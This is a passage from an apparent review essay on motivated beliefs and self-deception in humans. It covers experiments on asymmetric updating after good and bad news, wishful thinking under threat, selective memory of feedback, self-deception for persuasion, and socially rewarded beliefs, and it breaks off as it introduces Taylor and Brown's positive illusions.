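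Spiegler also objects that these agents never avoid information. Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that their agents might be happier with less information but would not choose to avoid it, because they do not realise that their beliefs are biased. The agents may still turn down a test that involves even a little expense or trouble, because someone already sure that she is healthy expects to learn nothing from it. This may be one reason many people at risk of Huntington's disease are never tested.

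Salonia's solution is to study choices people make in advance between options that determine both what they will learn and what they can do afterwards. In his example, someone decides how much money to give a stranger when only part of it will arrive. She enjoys thinking that her gift does a lot of good, so she may read too much into encouraging news and give more than she would if she read it without bias. Researchers could let her decide beforehand how much to give after each possible piece of news. If she wants the news but also wants to fix her gifts in advance, she probably expects to misread it. Under Salonia's assumptions, enough choices of this kind reveal a person's tastes, their prior beliefs and how they distort evidence.

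The method works only for people who foresee their own bias. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents trust their beliefs completely and would see no reason to limit their own future choices, so researchers would have to measure those beliefs another way.

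## Experiments on how people respond to good and bad news

If people shape their beliefs for comfort or motivation, good news should usually change their beliefs more than bad news does. Revising beliefs by different amounts in response to favourable and unfavourable evidence of equal strength is called asymmetric updating. Researchers have looked for it mainly in two kinds of experiment, one about future misfortunes and the other about people's own intelligence or looks.

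### The belief-update task

Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan used the first design in an influential 2011 study. Participants estimate their chance of various misfortunes, such as card fraud. After each estimate, they see how common the event is among people like them, and they later estimate their own chance again. Researchers classify the news as good or bad by comparing the average with the person's first estimate (Garrett and Sharot, 2023, *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*).

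Sharot's group reported that people changed their estimates of risk more after good news than after bad news. Suppose a woman puts her risk of card fraud at 40%, a man puts his at 20%, and both learn that the average is 30%. This is good news for her and bad news for him, and both estimates are 10 points from the average. The asymmetry would appear if she lowered her estimate by 8 points, to 32%, while he raised his by only 4, to 24%.

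In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) found a similar asymmetry when people estimated risks for the whole population, but prior beliefs could account for it. The asymmetry in people's estimates of their own risks held under different definitions of good news. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) reported that the asymmetry also appears for pleasant events, where good news means the event is more likely than expected.

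### How an unbiased person can look optimistic

The average risk in this task does not determine what a person should believe about their own risk. Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that people who update correctly can therefore appear biased.

For example, a woman might think that the average person has a 40% chance of getting some illness, but that her own chance is 20% because nobody in her family has had it. She therefore puts her odds at 0.375 times the average person's. If she keeps this ratio when she learns the true average, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

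| True average | Her correct new estimate | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | Bad news: moves 7 points when the gap was 30 |
| 30% | 14% | Bad news: moves 6 points the wrong way |
| 10% | 4% | Good news: moves 16 points when the gap was 10 |

She seems to resist bad news and readily accept good news, but she has made no mistake. In the middle row, 30% counts as bad news because it is above her estimate of her own risk, but it is actually good news because it is below her estimate of the average risk. Her belief that she is safer than average may be wishful, but if so, the bias is in her prior, not in her response to the news.

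Defenders of the task have repeated their analyses without the trials that the two definitions of good news classify differently. This removes cases like the middle row but leaves the contrast between the other two rows, so researchers also need to compare each person's revision with the one Bayes' rule requires. Garrett and Sharot, replying to Shah and colleagues in 2017, reported that people's updating is closer to Bayes' rule after good news than after bad.

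### Neutral events

If wishes cause the asymmetry, it should disappear for events that people don't care about. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Optimism where there is none*, with 300 participants across three preregistered versions of the task. People still revised their estimates more when they learned that a neutral event was less likely than they had thought, a pattern that would have looked like optimism if the events had been misfortunes.

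Garrett and Sharot (2023) dispute this, objecting that Burton and colleagues changed the response scale and the spread of true averages. In their own study, 100 participants judged 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. The true averages ran from 10% to 70% and participants could answer from 3% to 77%, which left similar room for error in both directions. For the events that each participant rated as neutral, they found no sign of a difference between upward and downward revisions (p = 0.74).

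Garrett and Sharot also reanalysed Burton and colleagues' data from four experiments with 500 participants. One of the four measures they tabulate shows a clear asymmetry, while the other three have p-values of 0.06 or 0.07. They count those three as failures to find a bias, but results this close to the usual threshold of 0.05 are poor evidence that there is no bias. Their new study was not preregistered, and Sharot helped to develop the original task.

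The criticism by Shah and colleagues could be right even if people update symmetrically about neutral events. The woman in the example looks biased because she thinks her risk is well below average, and people may be less inclined to think this about their chance of buying detergent than about their chance of getting ill.

The asymmetry does not always appear for serious events either. The first study in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025) included 109 people in its main analysis. About 43% gave more weight to good news and 48% to bad news, and the average difference was not significant.

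### What counts as a bias

Ulrike Hahn and Adam Harris argued in 2014 that researchers cannot call a judgment biased until they work out what an unbiased person would conclude. Tappin and Gadsby apply this argument to confirmation bias and motivated reasoning in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*. Many of the classic experiments show that people rate a study as more convincing when it matches their beliefs, which can be reasonable.

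Two people can both follow Bayes' rule and still disagree about the quality of the same evidence. Suppose half of all drug trials are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are no better than tossing a coin. A trial reports that a drug doesn't work. A doctor who was 90% sure that the drug works should now think there is a 74% chance that the trial was unsound. A doctor who was 90% sure that it doesn't work should put that chance at 38%.

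Tappin and Gadsby accept that if a Bayesian could produce almost any pattern of ratings, finding such a pattern does not show that people are Bayesian either. They place more weight on studies of what people believe after seeing the evidence. In five experiments by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, with more than 10,000 people and 52 political topics, unwelcome corrections never made people more confident in the mistaken belief. So if wishes affect how people respond to bad news, they usually weaken the response rather than reverse it.

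### Signals about intelligence and looks

In the second design, participants take an intelligence test, estimate the probability that they ranked in the top half of a group, and then receive feedback that is partly random. People with the same score can therefore receive different news. Because the researchers know how reliable the feedback is, they can calculate how much participants should revise their estimates, which gives a clearer standard for judging their responses.

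If each signal is right three times out of four, it has a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone who starts with a belief of 0.5 should move to 0.75 after a good signal and to 0.25 after a bad one. Economists often measure the weight a person gives a signal as an exponent on this ratio, so that 1 is the correct weight. A person who gives good news a weight of 0.5 and bad news a weight of 0.25 moves to 0.63 after a good signal and to 0.43 after a bad one. After one signal of each kind, a Bayesian is back at 0.5, but this person is at 0.57.

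Markus Möbius and colleagues (2022) studied how people respond to feedback on an IQ test. They reported that participants updated too little after both good and bad news, which economists call conservatism, and that they responded more to good news than to bad. Eil and Rao (2011) studied beliefs about intelligence and beauty in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*. Their participants stayed fairly close to Bayes' rule after good news. After bad news, they paid little attention to the strength of the evidence, responded much less predictably, and were reluctant to learn more.

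Later results are mixed. In *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, Coutts (2017) compared news about participants themselves, news about money and news with no value to them. Participants gave more weight to bad news than to good, the opposite of what Eil and Rao's results would predict. But they showed the same asymmetry when the news was neither good nor bad, so their wishes cannot easily explain it.

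Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, studied only news about money. He gave participants their prior probabilities, from 1/6 to 5/6, rather than relying on their own estimates. He found no asymmetry between responses to good and bad news, and the average response was close to Bayes' rule. He also found no sizeable group of asymmetric updaters that the average might have hidden.

Some apparent wishful thinking may come from other mistakes. In Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), *Belief Bias Identification*, participants guessed the proportion of red balls in an urn after seeing some draws. Many read too much into streaks of one colour. Once the analysis allowed for this, fewer participants seemed to be responding to what they wanted to be true, though pessimism still mattered for some.

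The experiments therefore provide little support for a general tendency to give good news more weight as soon as it arrives. The clearest evidence of this tendency comes from studies of people's opinions of themselves, which may matter more to them than small sums of money. But these studies differ from the others in many ways, so comparing them does not establish that self-image causes the difference in results.

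### Making the same news matter more

In *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, Drobner and Goerg (2022) varied how much an IQ test seemed to matter to participants' self-image while keeping the evidence the same. Participants updated their beliefs more optimistically when the test seemed to matter more.

Participants who received more bad news also played down the importance of the test. A person can thus accept a poor result but decide that it reflects little on them. Researchers who record only beliefs about the result will miss this defence.

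An earlier experiment by Drobner varied whether participants expected to find out the truth. Participants updated optimistically only when they did not expect to. This fits Chen's model, in which hope is less attractive when disappointment is near. Batmanov and Grigoryeva later reproduced all of the experiment's published results from the original data, which confirms the calculations but does not show that the result would recur with new participants.

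Motivation can also affect how people judge where evidence comes from. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) gave participants signals about their IQ scores that might come from the same source, in which case a repeated signal added no information. Participants tended to overlook this possibility, especially when the signals were flattering. The difference between flattering and unflattering signals disappeared in a control task unrelated to their intelligence. However, the difference was too small to make participants' overall updating asymmetric.

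People may also avoid accurate feedback. In *Protecting the ego*, Castagnetti and Schmacker let participants choose what kind of feedback to receive. Participants were less likely to choose the most informative feedback about their IQ rank than about a random number, even though accurate beliefs earned them money.

### Wishful thinking under threat

The most direct evidence that wishes change beliefs comes from *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), which reports five experiments with 1,714 participants. In the first, participants saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew in advance which tilt carried a one in three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds, whatever they answered. Accurate answers could earn them a prize.

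The dangerous tilt changed during the experiment, so the same pattern was sometimes dangerous and sometimes harmless. Participants who wanted to believe they were safe would more often mistake the dangerous pattern for the harmless one. The next three experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and used other visual tasks.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Drop in accuracy for threatening patterns |
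|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 221 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Loss of money | 16.5 points |
| 3 | 426 | Judge the overall tilt of eight patterns | Loss of money | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 407 | Say whether more dots are red or blue | Loss of money | 8.5 points |

Averaged over all these participants, accuracy was 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. Guessing would be right half the time, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing. In the first experiment, participants also stated how confident they were, under a payment scheme that rewarded honesty. Their confidence showed the same bias, so the threat seems to have affected what they believed, not just which button they pressed.

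Engelmann and colleagues based their predictions on a model like those of Brunnermeier and Parker and of Bénabou and Tirole. It measures wishful thinking, W, as the difference between a person's credence in the right answer when that answer is harmless and when it is threatening:

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how much the person suffers from dread, q is the chance that a dangerous pattern leads to a shock or loss, and Z is how bad that would be. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to deceive oneself, which increases as the evidence becomes clearer. Wishful thinking should therefore increase when the pattern is harder to see or the threat is worse, and decrease when the prize is larger.

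The prediction about clarity was right in all four experiments. With shocks, the bias was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and not statistically significant for the easier ones. The evidence for the prediction about the size of the threat was weaker. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people report more anxiety, but it increased the bias by only 2.7 points, which could easily have been chance.

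The fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever a particular pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever a particular pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. People facing losses showed a bias of about 14 points towards seeing the harmless pattern. Those hoping for gains showed a pessimistic bias of about 5 points. Some of them may have been hedging, since correctly answering that there was no gain gave them a chance of an accuracy prize to make up for it.

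This may explain why earlier experiments, which mostly used gains, produced conflicting results. Engelmann and colleagues report that other researchers repeated Mayraz's experiment on wishful price forecasts and found apparent pessimism instead.

If error management produced a fixed bias towards false alarms, people should see the threatening pattern too often, but participants saw it too rarely. However, they could do nothing to prevent the shock. A bias that adapts to the situation might have worked differently if they had been able to escape.

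These experiments show that the threat caused the bias, but not that the bias benefited people. More biased participants reported slightly more anxiety, perhaps because anxious people have more reason to deceive themselves. In the second experiment, participants with the larger prize at stake were right about threatening patterns 60.3% of the time, compared with 71.2% when no loss was possible. With a prize of £8, that difference was worth about £0.87.

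### Forgetting bad feedback

Bénabou and Tirole's model assumes that people can accept bad news when it arrives and forget it later. Zimmermann (2020) tested this in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*. Participants took a ten-question IQ test and estimated their chance of ranking in the top half of a group of ten. They then learned whether they had done better or worse than each of three randomly chosen members of the group. Zimmermann counted the feedback as good if they had beaten at least two of the three.

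He asked some participants for a new estimate during the same session and others a month later. In the first group, good feedback raised estimates by an average of 11 percentage points and bad feedback lowered them by 14. In the group asked a month later, estimates were 11 points higher after good feedback but only 4 points lower after bad. Among participants who received no feedback, the average estimate hardly changed over the month.

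Zimmermann then asked another 119 people to recall the feedback itself, offering €2 for a correct answer. About 20 minutes after receiving it, all but one remembered it. After a month, 91% of those with good feedback recalled it correctly, compared with 50% of those with bad feedback. The mistakes of those with bad feedback tended to be flattering. They were also worse at recalling that they had taken an IQ test at all, but no worse at recalling unrelated parts of the session.

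A quarter of the people who got bad feedback answered "I don't recall", compared with 4% of those who got good feedback. This answer earned nothing, so guessing would have been better. When a test of memory for numbers offered the same payments, only one of 45 people answered this way. Zimmermann concludes that people were keeping the bad feedback out of mind and had not completely forgotten it.

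Even participants who began with a low opinion of their performance remembered good feedback better than bad. This counts against the simpler explanation that people are usually optimistic about their intelligence and remember whatever fits their existing opinion.

The economist John Conlon has evidence for a different explanation, that people like to think about pleasant experiences and so remember them better. In his experiment, what participants chose to think about strongly affected what they could recall a week later. They then treated what they remembered as a fair sample, even when accurate beliefs would earn them money. They did not seem to choose their memories to influence their beliefs. If this is what usually happens, people's wishes do bias their beliefs, but the optimism is a side effect of the enjoyment they get from remembering.

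Selective memory can also affect investment decisions. *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) cites research by Katrin Gödker, Peiran Jiao and Paul Smeets in which investors were more likely to remember good results from their own stocks than bad ones. This distorted both their expectations and their later investments.

### Paying people to be accurate

Zimmermann's results support the economic models' prediction that people deceive themselves less when more is at stake. When he offered €50 instead of €2 for recalling the feedback, correct recall of bad feedback rose from 50% to 77%, close to the 85% for good feedback. The higher payment was a surprise, so it must have led people to search their memories harder.

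He also told another group, right after their feedback, that they would have to judge their rank again in a month and that accuracy would matter. A month later, bad feedback had lowered their estimates by 16 points, about as much as it did for people asked immediately.

Paying for accuracy reduced bias much less in the experiments with threats. Engelmann and colleagues made the prize for accuracy 20 to 200 times larger. Participants took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but the average bias did not fall significantly in any experiment. Other studies also suggest that some wishful beliefs are hard to change. Engelmann and colleagues cite Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who found that offering football fans up to $50 for accuracy did not correct their excessive optimism about their team.

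The dot task helps explain the difference. Participants had up to 40 seconds, so they could count the dots. Those who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. The larger prize reduced the bias among those who sometimes counted but made no clear difference among those who never did. This comparison is only suggestive, because participants chose whether to count.

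Engelmann and colleagues propose that self-deception may be effortless up to a limit set by the evidence. A larger prize for accuracy would then reduce bias only when people can respond by getting better evidence, either by counting dots or, as in Zimmermann's experiment, by searching their memories. They can't do this when an image flashes only briefly, because there is nothing left to look at. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, by contrast, bias should shrink as it costs people more money, even without better evidence.

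The results on payment also help answer Frankish's question about whether people believe flattering things or merely accept them. By his test, participants in the tilt experiments really believed they had seen the harmless pattern, since larger prizes did not clearly reduce their bias. The test is harder to apply to Zimmermann's participants, who may have sincerely believed they had done well until the offer of €50 gave them a reason to remember otherwise.

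## Theory and experiments on beliefs rewarded by other people

In most of the experiments so far, people had private reasons to want a belief, such as pride in their intelligence or fear of an electric shock. Other people can also reward a belief. A job applicant who thinks highly of herself may impress an interviewer, and a man who shares his neighbours' politics may find it easier to keep friends. One theory covers cases like the applicant's, where the belief makes her more convincing, and another covers cases like the man's, where the group approves of the belief itself.

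### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, he first made the suggestion in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. A liar may look nervous or hesitate, but someone who believes what they are saying has no lie to hide. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) adds two more advantages. Sincere speakers avoid the mental effort of lying, and people may punish them less if the claim turns out to be false.

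Suppose a seller would gain 500 by convincing a buyer that a faulty car is sound. If the seller knows about the fault, the buyer catches the lie 30% of the time, and the seller then loses the sale and 200 in goodwill. Lying is therefore worth 0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 200 = 290 on average. If the seller sincerely believes the car is sound and the buyer trusts him, he gains 500. The false belief is worth 210 more than the lie, so he benefits from it unless it costs him more than 210 in other ways, for example because he skips a repair and the car breaks down while he is driving it. If buyers caught only 5% of liars, lying would be worth 465, and the advantage would shrink to 35. The theory therefore depends on people being fairly good at spotting lies. If they are, sincerity gives a false belief an advantage over a bold policy, which Johnson and Fowler's model of overconfidence did not do.

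A seller who stops inspecting a car after the first good signs can come to sincerely believe something false about it without planning the error or ever having known the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers traditionally modelled self-deception on one person intentionally deceiving another. That model is open to Elster's objection to planning one's own errors.

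The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that self-deception is so useful, because overconfidence may backfire in the long run. Listeners who learn that a confident speaker is often wrong will stop trusting that speaker's confidence. People also deceive themselves when there is nobody to persuade. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a forum post, gives the example of someone playing a computer game at 10 pm who decides that going to bed half an hour late won't matter. It also points out that people often make excuses when an apology would be better received. Engelmann and colleagues' participants also had no audience when they mistook a threatening pattern for a harmless one. A habit that evolved for dealing with others might persist when people are alone, but persuasion is unlikely to be the only explanation for self-deception.

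### Beliefs that a group rewards

The philosopher Daniel Williams (2021), in *Socially adaptive belief*, argues that people form some beliefs in response to how they unconsciously expect others to react. His article for Cardiff University, *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), describes two kinds. People are biased towards beliefs they benefit from spreading, such as a high opinion of themselves or their group, and towards beliefs that display their loyalty. Trivers's theory mainly concerns the first kind, but a display of loyalty can succeed even if it persuades nobody that the belief is true.

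Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, sets out three conditions under which people are likely to hold beliefs for their social rewards:

- Being wrong does the individual almost no harm.
- Other people pay close attention to what the individual believes.
- The evidence is complicated enough that nobody can easily check the belief.

Joshi's main example is Susan, a voter who doesn't believe that humans are causing climate change. Suppose the wrong climate policy would cost her $10,000 over her lifetime, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Her expected loss from voting the wrong way is a tenth of a cent. If her friends and family share her view, changing her mind could do her far more harm than that. She also cannot settle the question through everyday observation. All three conditions hold, so she has a strong incentive to agree with the people around her,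 whatever the evidence.

Her incentives would be different if she were buying a house by the sea. If she underestimated the risk of flooding, she would bear most of the loss herself. The theory therefore predicts that people will be more realistic when a belief guides their own purchases than when it guides only their votes.

The calculation assumes that Susan cares mainly about herself. If the wrong policy would also cost each of 300 million other people $10,000, the expected harm from her vote is $300,000. Joshi thinks the benefits of being well informed are very small even for an altruistic voter, partly because rival candidates often end up with similar policies. But when the policies differ this much, a voter who cared about everyone equally would have an excellent reason to get the facts right.

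Susan could also keep her friends by saying she agrees with them while privately thinking otherwise. Joshi argues that actually agreeing may be easier, because people are fairly good at detecting insincerity and private beliefs tend to show in what someone says and does. Pretending is also uncomfortable, and Susan would have to keep track of who was listening. Rewards have limits, though, since most people could not believe that 2 + 2 = 5 even for a billion dollars. Joshi, following Kunda, thinks incentives work by biasing how people search for and assess evidence, which is why it matters that the evidence is complicated.

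Joshi concludes that people should be less confident in a belief when they notice that the three conditions hold. He compares them to pilots at high altitude, who know that a lack of oxygen can impair their judgment without their noticing and so rely on procedures set in advance. The advice is sensible, but it also applies to true beliefs. In a town where everyone accepts climate science, a resident has the same social reasons to agree. She should give less weight to how obvious the conclusion feels to her and her neighbours, but the scientific evidence for it is no weaker.

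### Markets for rationalisations

If people need a respectable justification before they can believe what they want, they have a reason to reward anyone who supplies one. In *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (2022), Williams argues that when many people want to believe similar things, others compete to provide justifications in return for money or social rewards. His main example is political media. A commentator can gain an audience by finding the flaws in a climate study so that Susan doesn't have to find them herself.

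In Williams's account, the audience already wants the conclusion and is looking for reasons to believe it, whereas the usual picture of propaganda has clever speakers misleading a gullible public. If Williams is right, refuting one argument may do little good, because someone else will be rewarded for supplying another. He thinks changing what communities reward would help more.

A market for rationalisations can look much like an ordinary market for information. If Susan sincerely thinks that the newspaper that agrees with her is reliable and another is not, she will buy the one she trusts. A better sign of a market for rationalisations would be readers who preferred a flattering source even after learning that it was less accurate.

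### Confidence before an interview

Researchers have tested Trivers's theory by telling some people that they will soon have to persuade others. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 people an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. The researchers told half the participants that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face interviews, that they had scored in the top two of their group. All participants then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, with a €3 prize to encourage honest answers.

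Since two people in every four are in the top two, accurate estimates would average about 50%. People who did not know about the interviews gave an average of 57.8%, while those who expected to be interviewed gave 62.0%. This difference was barely significant, and not significant without one unusually pessimistic person in the comparison group. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

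To test whether confidence helps, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave the candidates feedback that was right three times out of four, so some became more or less confident by chance. In the interviews, each candidate said only one sentence, stating how likely they thought they were to be in the top two. Employers earned more if they judged the candidates accurately. Each extra percentage point of confidence produced by the feedback raised a candidate's rating by about 0.32 points. Most of this effect remained when the analysis controlled for the probability the candidate stated, so their manner seems to have mattered too.

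The results therefore support both steps of Trivers's theory, but the combined effect is small. Expecting an interview raised confidence by about 4 points in the first experiment and 6 in the second. If this extra confidence affects ratings in the same way as confidence produced by feedback, it would raise a candidate's rating by only 1 to 2 points out of 100. The employers' ratings of four candidates also had to add up to 200, so self-deception could raise one candidate's rating only by lowering the ratings of others.

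If the theory is right, sincere confidence should help more when listeners are better at spotting lies. In a third of the interview sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson in detecting lies. Confidence appeared to bring no benefit in those sessions, contrary to the prediction, but very few of the candidates happened to receive misleading feedback, so the researchers could not separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

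In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) paid some participants to judge their own test performance accurately and others to convince people that they had done well. Those who expected to persuade others overestimated themselves more and looked for information in ways likely to bring good news. Their extra confidence made them more persuasive. The effect on confidence was again small, about two-thirds of a question on a scale of 31.

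### Gathering one-sided information

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, looked more closely at how people convince themselves. They asked 306 people online to write a speech about a fictional man called Mark and offered a bonus for being persuasive. Some had to present him as likable, some as unlikable, and the rest could describe whatever impression they formed. Before writing, participants watched short videos of him and could stop after any of them. Some saw Mark return a wallet at the start and punch a friend later, while others saw his bad behaviour first.

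Participants offered a bonus for making a man named Mark look likable stopped watching videos of him sooner when the favorable ones came first. They then thought better of him, and other participants found their speeches about him more convincing. Those who had to make him look bad showed the reverse pattern.

People who stopped watching early changed what they knew, like the farmer who stopped checking for rain. They might then have reasoned sensibly from the videos they had watched, without knowing that Mark would later punch someone. The experiment also gives only indirect evidence that people wrote better speeches because they believed them, since the researchers randomly assigned tasks and video orders but not opinions. People who thought well of Mark may have written better speeches because they had more good material in mind.

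### Debaters who come to believe their side

University debating competitions provide a more natural test, because organisers assign debaters to a side at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, answered a survey, debated for an hour and then answered another survey.

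The surveys included questions about claims that would help one side if true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, debaters estimated the chance that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. They also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms, which measured their opinion of the case rather than of their own skill.

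Before they knew their sides, the two groups had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for the motion were 7 points more confident in facts that favoured it than those arguing against. They were also 6 points more confident that the case for the motion would win elsewhere. An hour of hearing the other side did not reliably narrow either gap. The next day, the gap in factual beliefs was still about four-fifths of its size after the debate.

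The researchers also let debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The debaters' side had no clear effect on this choice before the debate and only a small one afterwards. Across all three measures, the average effect was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies. To explain this difference, Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may choose especially divisive topics and that journals may prefer to publish large effects.

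At the two online tournaments, raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. The judges, who had no side to defend, answered the same factual questions and had about a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with 65% or 66% for the debaters. The bias therefore cost debaters about €2 on average when the prize was €50. Debaters whose beliefs fitted their side got slightly better scores, but the relationship fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance, so there is only weak evidence that the bias helped them.

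Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the same data in several other ways and confirmed the main results. They also compared factual beliefs before and after debaters learned their side. People arguing for a motion moved 9 points towards it, while people arguing against it hardly moved. This could be because only arguing in favour is persuasive, or because hearing the motion made everyone about 5 points more favourable to it and each side shifted a further 4 points in its own direction. Schwardmann and colleagues, using the judges as a benchmark, concluded that both sides persuaded themselves equally.

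### Self-deception or a biased sample of arguments

The debaters may have convinced themselves without any tendency to believe what is useful. Preparing a speech means looking for arguments on one side, and on average debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. They might then have judged the motion by the arguments they had in mind, forgetting that their search was one-sided. This could produce a gap in beliefs even if each argument had only a small effect. If one extra argument adds 13% to the odds a debater gives a case of winning, debaters on opposite sides who would otherwise have said 50% will end up 6 percentage points apart.

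Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that the imbalance in arguments accounted for 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs. The rest of each effect might come from a wish to believe, or from differences in the arguments that counting them doesn't capture. Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved for persuading others, and that people persuade themselves as a by-product. The debating results fit this theory and Trivers's equally well.

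A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues varied when people learned which side they were on. Pairs of people negotiated a settlement in a fictitious trial, and they disagreed more about what was fair if they learned their roles before reading the case than if they learned them afterwards. Another team repeated the experiment in 2019 and found an effect about half as large.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, applied this method to real proposals from US state ballots. Participants read four pieces of information about a proposal and then argued for or against it. Some knew which side they would argue before they read the information, and others learned it afterwards. Everyone had seen the information and knew their side by the time they gave their final opinions, so under Bayesian updating the order should make no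 difference.

Among people who learned their side only after reading, those arguing for a proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Making an argument may explain the 7%, but knowing one's side while reading must account for the rest of the 12%. Participants who knew their side early were also especially likely to use the information that supported it, though they did not remember that information significantly better.

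Everyone received a mixture of points for and against, so the shift cannot be explained by people having gathered different information. It does not show that they wanted to believe their own side, because anyone preparing a speech will pay more attention to material they can use. Zhang and Rand (2025), in *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*, tested whether such attention could explain the shift. According to Little and Nunnari, paying people to attend to particular information had a similar effect to giving them a position to argue. Selective attention may therefore be enough to explain much of the shift, which favours the by-product explanation over a special capacity for self-deception.

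The effect may also depend on who bears the consequences of a mistake. Little and Nunnari mention a 2025 study by Pace and colleagues that found no similar order effect when people were deciding what to consume. This fits Joshi's first condition, since consumers bear the consequences of their own choices, but the experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Professing and believing

Someone who repeats their group's opinions may not believe them. In *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, Westra compares two people. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves the marble to a box. When she returns, she looks in the basket, but she will change her mind as soon as she sees the marble in the box. George, a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory, told a television interviewer in 2021 that Donald Trump was still president and was running the military. But he would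 not accept that Trump was therefore to blame for what had happened in Afghanistan.

Some philosophers think George's attitude is closer to make-believe and serves to express his identity. Others think it is an ordinary belief. People can hold inconsistent beliefs if they store them separately and rarely bring them together, so George may have an ordinary belief even though he refuses to draw the obvious conclusion.

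Westra is largely neutral on this question but argues that people have two concepts of belief, one for predicting what others will do and one for keeping track of loyalties. If Sally looked in the box first, we would conclude that we had been wrong about her belief. If George admitted that Trump was not president, his fellow believers might call him disloyal. People seem to mark this difference in how they speak. In one experiment, they were more likely to say that someone "believes" an aspirin was not a cure when the person's reasons were religious than when the aspirin had failed before.

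Frankish's test of paying people to be accurate can help here too. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, John Bullock and others found that such payments reduce the differences between partisans' answers to factual questions. Some of those differences may therefore be expressions of loyalty, although the payments may also have made people think harder, as payments did in Zimmermann's experiments.

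The candidates and debaters are more likely to have believed what they said, because they answered privately and gained by being accurate. Schwardmann and colleagues cite similar evidence from outside the laboratory, a study of financial advisers who put their own money into the underperforming funds they earned commission for selling. The advisers evidently believed in the funds, but they may have done so before they started selling them, so their behaviour is better evidence of sincerity than of self-persuasion.

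### Trust in one's own side

People may also agree with their group because they think it is usually right. A voter who has not studied a proposal can reasonably treat her party's support as evidence for it. That support would then change her mind even if nobody rewarded her for agreeing.

Little and Nunnari tested this in another experiment, with 1,500 Democrats and Republicans. They chose six ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully show participants either Democrats in favour and Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a reason for or against each proposal, either before or after they saw the endorsements.

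Support from a participant's own party had more than twice as much influence as a favourable reason. But endorsements did not matter more when they came before the reasons, as they should have if party loyalty had distorted how people read the reasons. Participants also did not better remember reasons that fitted their party's position. We would expect these results if people treated their party's support as ordinary evidence. Loyalty could still have shaped how much they trusted their party, which changing the order would not reveal.

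Michael Thaler's 2024 experiment, as Little and Nunnari describe it, was designed so that trust could not explain the result. People first gave an estimate that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message, which might be false, that the true answer was higher or lower than their estimate. Since they considered both equally likely, neither message should have seemed more trustworthy, but they tended to trust the one that moved them towards what they wanted to believe.

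Thaler's experiment separates wishes from trust, but it doesn't show whether the wishes come from loyalty to a group, pride or hope. A more direct test of Williams's theory would vary whether a group will reward a belief and then measure the belief in private.

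## Observational studies of whether biased believers fare better

Experiments can show that a wish changes a belief, but they rarely last long enough to show whether the believer ends up better off. To find out, researchers usually compare the lives of people who already hold more or less hopeful beliefs. These comparisons can cover many years, but people who differ in their beliefs also differ in health, luck and ability.

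### Taylor and Brown's claim

Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, challenged psychologists' long-held assumption that mentally healthy people see themselves and the world accurately. They argued that most healthy people overrate themselves, their control over events and their prospects, and that these positive illusions help them to be happy, care about others and work productively, perhaps most of all after a setback.

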